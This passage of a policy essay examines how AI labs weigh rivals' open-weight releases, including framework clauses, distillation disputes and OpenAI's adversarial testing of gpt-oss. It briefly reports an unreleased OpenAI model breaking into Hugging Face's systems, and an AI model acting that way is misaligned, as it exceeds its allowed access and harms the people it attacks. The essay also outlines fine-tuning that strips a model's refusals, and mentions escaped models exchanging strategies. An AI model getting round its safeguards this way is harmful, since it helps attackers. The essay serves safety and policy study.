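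At least some of this testing came after the release. The researchers took comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude 3.7 Sonnet until February. Those results could not have influenced the decision to publish R1, though they could have influenced later ones. Like Meta's tests of Llama 2, they measure how often a model misbehaves, so they can't support or refute a claim about marginal risk. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek had previously evaluated the most serious "frontier risks", but the *Nature* paper was its first peer-reviewed article to give details about risk.

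Others in China worried about open weights. The same month, a standards body associated with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, warned that opening models would make faults harder to repair and help criminals train "malicious models". In 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without refusing, though it was much less capable at them than the best American models. Moonshot still published the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, that November. A lab could defend that choice by pointing to the gap in capability, but Moonshot still acted as one would expect of a competitor, because the findings about its safeguards did not visibly slow it down.

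### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain part of the Chinese labs' speed. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. In the R1 paper, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind R1, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs reached 72.6%. A developer could do something similar with a closed model by buying enough answers.

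In January 2025, OpenAI accused Chinese companies of training on rivals' outputs, and suspicion fell on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers replied in the documents published with the *Nature* paper that R1's success did not depend on such training, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They denied including such text on purpose. Outsiders cannot fully check either account without DeepSeek's training data.

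Anthropic made its own accusations against Chinese labs in 2026. Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot that summer of covertly distilling Fable, but defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from the company's systems.

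The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered circumstantial evidence that Moonshot copied Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general skills and programming but little about attacks. K3 fit this pattern, with strong results on general tests and weak ones on cyberattacks. But Chinese models had trailed American ones in this area since early 2025, well before Fable existed, so the weakness alone does not show copying.

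If Kratsios meant Fable 5, distillation could have improved K3 but not produced it. Moonshot had at most about five weeks between Fable 5's launch on 9 June and K3's on 16 July, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time. Five weeks might be enough to collect answers for a last stage of training, but it is not enough to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

If the accusations are even partly right, closed releases help make capabilities public. A lab in the United States sells access to a new model, a rival trains on its answers and publishes the weights, and the next developer can say the capability was already available. The American lab could not assume that the open model would have existed anyway, because its own product helped create it. Keeping the weights private would still have slowed the spread of some skills. A rival can copy only what the service will do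 for customers, so abilities that the owner's filters block should reach open models more slowly than everyday programming does.

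## What the labs' safety policies say about rivals' releases

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu released their models without arguing that others had already published something similar. Several American companies had written a form of that argument into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025. They found that at least six of the frameworks compare the company's own risk with that of competitors' models.

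### The six frameworks

Anthropic wrote the first of these clauses. In September 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. On 15 October 2024, three months before R1, it adopted a much wider clause that let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. A forecast was enough, so the clause could apply before the rival released anything. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include this clause among the eleven notable changes it lists for the October 2024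 version.

| Company | Date | How rivals' models count | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | None stated |
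| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | None, because this is a definition |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | None, because this is part of every assessment |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models | None, because this is part of every assessment |
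| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | Five, described below |

Anthropic and OpenAI would each have to decide to use their clauses. Meta would not need to make such a decision, because its 2025 framework built the comparison with other models into its definition of danger. A model that could help terrorists only as much as a rival's public model might never count as critical, since the catastrophe could have happened without it. Williams and colleagues note that Meta did not explain how it applied this test.

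OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the strictest conditions for adjusting requirements in response to a rival's release. The clause applies when a rival's system reaches "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a shorter version that ends "we may adjust our requirements".

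OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Before it releases any highly capable model, an internal safety group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. The five conditions don't apply to that decision, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's ordinary safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered anything.

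These clauses rely on the claim that one more release adds little harm, not on a rival's track record showing that models are safer than people feared. OpenAI assumes the opposite, that a rival's careless release could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm". A lab that used the clause would relax its safeguards when it thought the world had become more dangerous.

### The Seoul deadline and R1

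Four of the six frameworks came out in February 2025, within weeks of R1, but a deadline agreed in May 2024 explains the timing better than R1 does. At the AI summit in Seoul that month, leading AI companies, including all six in the table, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress with the Seoul commitments and cited the framework it had published in December 2023, so it had no need to publish a new one.

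The deadline does not explain what the companies wrote about rivals, and their wording differed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so there is no earlier text that could show whether R1 changed anything. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no passage about competitors, but its February version did. The company could have added it after R1, but Anthropic's clause was already based on the same worry, that one developer's precautions achieve little if others take none.

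R1 is more likely to have influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's first framework did not mention competitors' models as a baseline, and the company added the clause in April, three months after R1, with no summit deadline to meet. But Anthropic had already set a precedent that OpenAI could have followed, so the timing does not establish that R1 influenced the change.

### Revisions up to December 2026

Google DeepMind went the other way from OpenAI. In September 2025 it removed the line saying that its use of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It kept a narrower provision that lets it lower security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is easier to defend, because security protects the weights from theft, and a thief gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download one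 that is about as capable. Google DeepMind also still described its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights. It is less clear whether they may do the same when deciding how to prevent misuse or accidents.

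Meta's second framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces most of the company's original test. A model now needs safeguards if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if another model could contribute as much. Meta kept the phrase "uniquely enable" for one part of the highest risk level. It also changed its baseline, so that an outcome now counts only if people could not bring it about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. At least on paper, Meta can therefore no longer treat its own models as harmless because of rivals' models.

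Anthropic changed its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had earlier promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. The first group includes a promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they already are. This promise is firmer than the 2024 clause it replaced because it does not depend on what competitors do.

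Anthropic also set a procedure for using the "already out there" argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must publish that comparison and explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide and inform them afterwards.

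The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a harsher summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He is right that the unconditional promise is gone, but a rival's release does not automatically permit Anthropic to follow. Anthropic must still weigh the risks against the benefits and defend its decision in public.

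The clause on rivals in OpenAI's April 2025 framework probably still stands, because no replacement framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, and a forthcoming model, Astra, appeared to have reached Critical capability in hacking. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention rivals' releases. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes its safeguards from training to release.

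### Has any lab used a clause?

No lab appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected competitors to behave badly, but in July 2026 it still said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. It did not need the clause to release gpt-oss, because it concluded that the model fell short of High capability.

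OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to relax its rules when Astra turned out to be so capable. Instead, *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first Critical model and said that this required stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not intend the clause on rivals' releases as an excuse to relax its rules. But perhaps no rival had met the clause's conditions by then, in which case OpenAI could not have invoked it.

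Anthropic would have to declare such an argument in a document like its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report uses eight claims to argue that the company's models will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. One claim is that the models probably have no strong covert abilities. None of the eight headings mentions competitors, but they cover only one kind of risk, for which the comparison with rivals is especially weak.

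The other four companies' silence is weaker evidence that comparisons with rivals did not affect their decisions, because their frameworks do not clearly require them to announce such an effect. Meta's 2025 definition, for example, could have lowered a model's rating without anyone invoking a separate provision.

### What a lab would have to establish

Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning behind the clauses is intuitively sensible, since a lab's expensive safeguards may not make the world noticeably safer if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere. They list three things a lab would have to establish before acting on this reasoning, and find that no framework explains how the company would establish them.

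First, the lab must show that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold. Labs have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a lab may have only the rival's published scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If the lab overestimates the rival's model, it will lower its own safeguards without justification.

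The lab must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders who test a model cannot see everything its developer does. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. A lab under competitive pressure is likely to overestimate its own safeguards and underestimate its rival's.

Finally, the lab must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. That requires a definition of "meaningfully", but OpenAI gave no figure, and neither did Anthropic, which used the word "small" instead.

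The first two steps are much easier when a rival's model is open-weight. A lab can download the model, fine-tune it and test what it can do, and the lab knows that anyone can remove the safeguards. These clauses would therefore be easiest to use in response to an open-weight release. The lab would still have to show that the model was dangerous enough. Kimi K3, for instance, was much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models.

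For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold if total risk is to stay the same:

- Criminals must know about the less protected model. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon and only 30 have heard of it. If the maker of a more famous model lowers its safeguards, the other 70 get help they would not have had.
- Switching must be easy. It usually is between two chatbots, but moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model may take hardware and skill that a casual criminal lacks.
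- The two models must not be more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker could use each for the part of a task it does best.

These conditions are necessary even when the two models are equally capable overall.

Accidents are different because they don't depend on a criminal choosing between models. Chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice or make a mental illness worse, and the number of such cases grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a careless rival has 10 million users and causes 10 serious incidents a year per million, while a careful lab has 30 million users and causes 2 per million. Together they cause 100 + 60 = 160 incidents a year. If the careful lab lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 100 + 300 = 400, even though its product is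 no less safe than one already on the market. The total would stay the same only if the less protected product drew all its users from an equally careless one.

The risk that humans lose control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems. If each poorly protected model has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99% for two models and 9.6% for ten. Models trained in similar ways might fail for the same reasons, in which case the total risk would grow more slowly. It could also grow faster if, as Williams and colleagues suggest might happen, escaped models exchange code or strategies, or make each other's behaviour worse.

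### Ten small steps

Even a lab that makes all these judgments correctly can contribute to a large increase in risk if the industry keeps moving the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 2%, and each new release raises that chance by 5% of its current level. Every lab compares its model with the latest one on the market.

| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
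|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.21% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.55% | 5% | 28% |
| 8 | 2.95% | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 3.26% | 5% | 63% |

If each release raises the risk by 5%, ten releases raise it to about 1.63 times its original level (1.05^10). If the industry had a rule that no release may add more than 10%, all ten would pass when compared with the previous model, but the second would already fail when compared with the original 2%, because the total increase would be 10.25%.

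A lab can also pass a stricter rule by taking smaller steps. If the limit were 3% per release, labs could split each improvement into two releases of about 2.5% and reach the same 63% after twenty releases. Risk also grows faster when more labs add to it. If ten labs each add 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. Williams and colleagues call this gradual version the "boiling frog" and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless company leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

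OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to is meant to prevent a race to lower safeguards. The promise keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but if that rival lowers its safeguards again, OpenAI may lower its own further.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem because it doesn't change when rivals release stronger models. For the most serious biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta similarly uses a world without general-purpose AI. Labs use these baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic can still consider competitors when it decides whether to release a dangerous model, but it must report the danger either way. Its policy explicitly requires it to acknowledge models that pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even when it thinks its own share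 of that risk is small.

### Objections and the labs' defence

Some critics reject the whole approach, arguing that a laboratory whose poor security gave it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic could not excuse itself by pointing to another that was just as careless. Williams and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a regulator would hardly let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They mention virus research as a partial exception, since people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work on the same virus. But AI developers did not work under the strict regulation that applies to those laboratories.

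The excuse might not work in court either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have given him cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A lab that recognised a danger and then lowered its safeguards because a competitor had none would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

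Critics add that only three to ten companies develop frontier models, so one company's share of the risk cannot be tiny. If the total chance of human extinction were 10% and ten companies shared it equally, each would account for one percentage point, which few people would accept from any other industry.

But the last company to join may add much less than an equal share of the risk. The table compares two cases. In the first, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe, and the first to succeed decides what happens to the world. In the second, each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

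| Developers | Total risk, extreme case | Added by the last one | Total risk, mild case | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points | 1.00% | 1.00 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

In the extreme case, the third developer adds only 2.9 points of the 89% risk. In the mild case, it adds almost exactly a third of the total. The "already out there" argument is therefore strongest when other companies have already made the risk very high. All three developers can also use it at once. Each can take the other two as given, calculate that it adds 2.9 points, and go ahead. Together they create an 89% risk that would be zero if all of them stopped. The paper on intolerable risk thresholds likewise rejects comparison with existing models as a sufficient test for open releases.

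The labs agree that this is a collective action problem but draw a different conclusion. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI makes the more modest point that a careless rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk.

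The defence is stronger as a reason to stay in the market than as a reason to lower safeguards. In the chatbot example, if the careful lab withdraws and its 30 million users all move to the careless rival, total incidents rise from 160 to 400, the same as if the lab stays and drops its safeguards. The lab's best choice in the example is therefore to stay and keep them. The defence supports lower safeguards only if the lab could not compete with them in place, and none of the six frameworks openly makes that argument. Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards take time and money, but can also attract customers and skilled staff and prepare a company for future regulation.

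Anthropic also responds to critics who reject marginal risk as a justification for building dangerous AI. It says it builds its models because it expects them to do more good than harm, and that its presence improves the industry. This argument differs from the claim that the danger already exists, and it needs evidence that the company makes other developers more careful.

### Do any policies tighten when rivals are stricter?

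A lab that responded evenly to its rivals would raise its safeguards when they were more careful as well as lower them when they were less so. Anthropic's policy is the only one of the six known to include explicit promises of this kind. An appendix on competitors, part of the policy since the February 2026 rewrite, has three of them in its July version:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
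| Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

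A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Below that level, only the third promise applies.

The first promise resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. That promise no longer applies once a competitor catches up, even if the model is as dangerous as before. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless company can cancel it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

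The other policies offer less. Meta evaluates comparable outside models before a release, and its assessment of the remaining risk includes reported incidents involving other models. Bad news about a rival's model could therefore make Meta more cautious, although the framework does not promise a particular response. OpenAI's policy has no matching clause for when rivals are stricter. OpenAI became stricter in 2026 after evidence emerged about its own systems. Following the Hugging Face breach and the first signs of Astra's abilities, it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, measures it described as costly.

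Anthropic went further in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock-market listing. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The first promise in the appendix could have required such a pause if Anthropic believed it was well ahead, but the company has also said it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

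In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one company's release hardly matters once others have published something similar. The pause was a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than a full withdrawal would have been, because it applied only to new models, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to look careful as well as reasons to keep growing. Still, Anthropic held back new models while its competitors were free to release theirs, and its 2024 clause would have given it an argument for releasing them if a competitor had been careless.

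## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss against models already public

Before publishing the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, after two postponements, OpenAI trained private copies of the model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make them. It then compared the biology copy with other companies' strongest open-weight models, although its safety framework did not require the comparison. Meta had compared Llama 3.1 with the internet a year earlier, but no other lab is known to have tested the "already out there" argument so directly against rivals' models before a release.

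### Playing the attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and four colleagues at OpenAI examined how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, whether it advanced what models could do in biology or hacking, and how much more a determined user could get out of it after release. They altered the model before testing it, as an attacker would, whereas earlier developers had mostly tested their models as shipped.

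OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, it trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with its own reinforcement learning system. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Further training produced one version for biology, which also practised searching the web, and another for hacking. OpenAI released neither version and described the training only in outline.

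OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also used a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, to stand in for what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI had already classed o3 below "High" capability, so a copy of gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 would presumably fall below High too. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

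### What the tests found

Four of the biology tests were OpenAI's own, two of them designed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more.

| Biology test | Expert score | Biology copy against o3 | Biology copy against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
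| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: faults in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Not combined | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web search |

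The copy beat the experts on the long-answer questions, where the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to reply. The copy did much worse at diagnosing failed laboratory work. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below even the median expert, who scored 42%.

OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on the know-how questions. Wallace and colleagues put the biology copy of gpt-oss a point above o3, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists o3 as the best performer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3. The difference is probably because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, though a point in either direction means little here.

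The hacking copy was less impressive. It trained on 264 security puzzles, each of which involves breaking into a deliberately flawed program, and scored three points below o3 on a separate, professional-level set. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The extra training helped little because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and because its failures came mostly from wasting time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code offline might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

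For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. It therefore checked whether the capability was already public only for biology, and its reassurance about cyberattacks was based entirely on gpt-oss being weak at hacking.

### Why make the comparison at all?

OpenAI wrote in the model card that its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, had concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after the hostile training. OpenAI also concluded in the card that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model, without any hostile training, scored close to the biology copy.

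The advisory group's conclusion that gpt-oss did not reach High was enough to allow the release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse only from High upwards. OpenAI could have released gpt-oss even if no Chinese company had ever published a model. Without that conclusion, the comparison with rivals would not have justified the release. If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI could have tried to use the framework's clause on competitors, but that clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which is hard with weights that anyone can retrain.

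So the rules did not require the comparison, but it may have been a precaution. Biology was where gpt-oss was strongest, and in July OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in that field. If the advisory group had misjudged gpt-oss, releasing it would do less damage because similar models were already public. That is a sensible reason to run the test, particularly for a release that nobody can undo.

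The comparison may also have served to justify a decision OpenAI had already made. OpenAI introduced its research question with the words "Given our plan to release gpt-oss as open weights". It did not state beforehand what result would have changed that plan, and it never defined a "significant" advance. The biology copy and the unmodified gpt-oss both clearly beat the open rivals on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but neither finding delayed the release.

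OpenAI published the result that was least convenient for it and updated the comparison as new models came out. SecureBio could compare the biology copy of gpt-oss only with R1-0528, the main rival at first, and found that the copy generally did better. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, OpenAI added both and concluded that they had caught up with gpt-oss on most biology tests.

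Kimi K2 came out on the day of OpenAI's second postponement. Without that delay, OpenAI would have had weaker public models to compare gpt-oss with, or very little time to test the new one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed for this reason. But while it was testing gpt-oss, the model went from somewhat ahead of public models to roughly level with them, because two competitors had released theirs. The abilities of gpt-oss itself stayed the same.

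OpenAI learned from those releases that people could already get similar help elsewhere. It did not learn whether that help was dangerous, since neither rival model had been public for more than a few weeks and OpenAI cited no evidence of what people had done with them.

### What METR saw and what it did not judge

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published its own account in October 2025.

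The reviewers had worked from an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a hostile version of o4-mini, a smaller closed model. They also spent an hour questioning OpenAI's researchers. They gave their advice before OpenAI ran its final experiments on gpt-oss, but OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

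METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of them revealed that an early version of the ProtocolQA test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model. OpenAI also trained the biology copy on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures, described its imagined attacker more precisely, and separated refusals from wrong answers. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI had partly addressed. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all three reviewers.

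The METR recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was to say clearly what makes a model High and why, which was the most important judgment in the study. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

The secrecy matters because o3 was already close to OpenAI's High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. One reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it is an imperfect test of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal that no other test did. Without it, o3 would have beaten the experts on all the remaining original tests. After hearing from the reviewers, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, and o3 and gpt-oss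 both fell short of its expert baseline too. The case that gpt-oss was below High in biology therefore rested largely on its weak results in laboratory troubleshooting. That may well be the skill a novice most needs help with, but outsiders cannot check how OpenAI weighed it against the tests on which its models beat the experts.

METR said it had not assessed gpt-oss as a whole or considered whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had asked it only whether the criteria for High were clear, not whether they were valid. METR also did not consider developers with more money than the imagined attacker, such as a biology company that might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the stronger version.

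METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR said that its conclusions did not change during that process, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the early draft and the published study differed on the thresholds. The review is good evidence that OpenAI made a serious attempt to find the model's worst case and changed its tests when outsiders found faults, but it does not endorse the release.

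### What equal scores can hide

OpenAI chose to compare gpt-oss with the best open-weight models available that month, the baseline most favourable to a release. gpt-oss would probably have added much more compared with the internet alone or with the open models of a year earlier. Özcan and colleagues say that precedent, like ideology and commercial pressure, should not determine whether a developer opens a model.

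Within that baseline, however, OpenAI gave gpt-oss web search and trained it for misuse, while it mostly tested rival models as their developers had released them. An attacker who put the same effort into Kimi K2 would probably get more out of it than OpenAI's tests did. The tests may therefore overstate gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

Some of the tests could not have shown a gap between the models. Every model answered the long questions about biological threats well, so those questions no longer distinguish between capable models. On the know-how questions, all the models scored between 63% and 80%. Every model scored zero on the simulated network attacks, so the scores can't be used to tell which came closest to succeeding.

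Small tests also make small differences hard to detect. SecureBio's virology test had 101 questions, so if a model gets half of them right, its true ability could be about ten points higher or lower. A gap of three to five points on that test alone could easily be chance. Averaging four tests helps, but "within noise" still means only that OpenAI could not detect a difference.

Even a perfect comparison of scores would not measure harm, because most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that specialists think hold attackers back, and people took part only to set the baselines. In Meta's 2024 experiment with Llama 3, whatever its weaknesses, teams of people did try to plan something with the model's help.

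The scores also leave out the cost of running a model, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. R1 needs data-centre hardware, whereas the larger gpt-oss fits on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. By OpenAI's figures, the smaller gpt-oss scored 71.5% on PhD-level science questions, the same score DeepSeek had reported for R1 that January. The two companies may have tested differently, and the questions covered general science, not weapons work. Still, R1 had not already made this capability available to a person with one good computer. DeepSeek's own small models were the fairer comparison for that person, but OpenAI did not include them.

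OpenAI's worst case may not have been the worst possible. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data, used simple tools and gave the hacking copy no practice on real, undiscovered software flaws. They had also halved the amount of biology in some collections of the model's original training data, and an attacker could put such material back. Their evidence suggests that this would not help much, since o4-mini, trained without the cut, did about as well on biology as gpt-oss. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests of this kind can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

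Once OpenAI released gpt-oss, the model and its lead on TroubleshootingBench became part of the baseline for the next lab. Wallace and colleagues recognized that such small steps could add up, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. OpenAI could then justify a release only by comparison with rivals, which is the weaker of its two arguments.

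### How later labs justified open releases

Few developers have copied the method. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it relied on the release thresholds in its safety framework. In the safety section of its announcement, Meta did not compare the model's dangers with those of any other model.

Meta's current framework explains the omission, since it does not let a rival's chatbot excuse a dangerous release. In that respect, Meta's standard was stricter than the one OpenAI met with its comparison. Yet Meta has compared its closed models with competitors. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the original Muse Spark with the company's risk thresholds and with similar families of models, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* of July 2026 does the same for the successor. The comparison would have been more useful for the open model, whose release Meta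 could not reverse.

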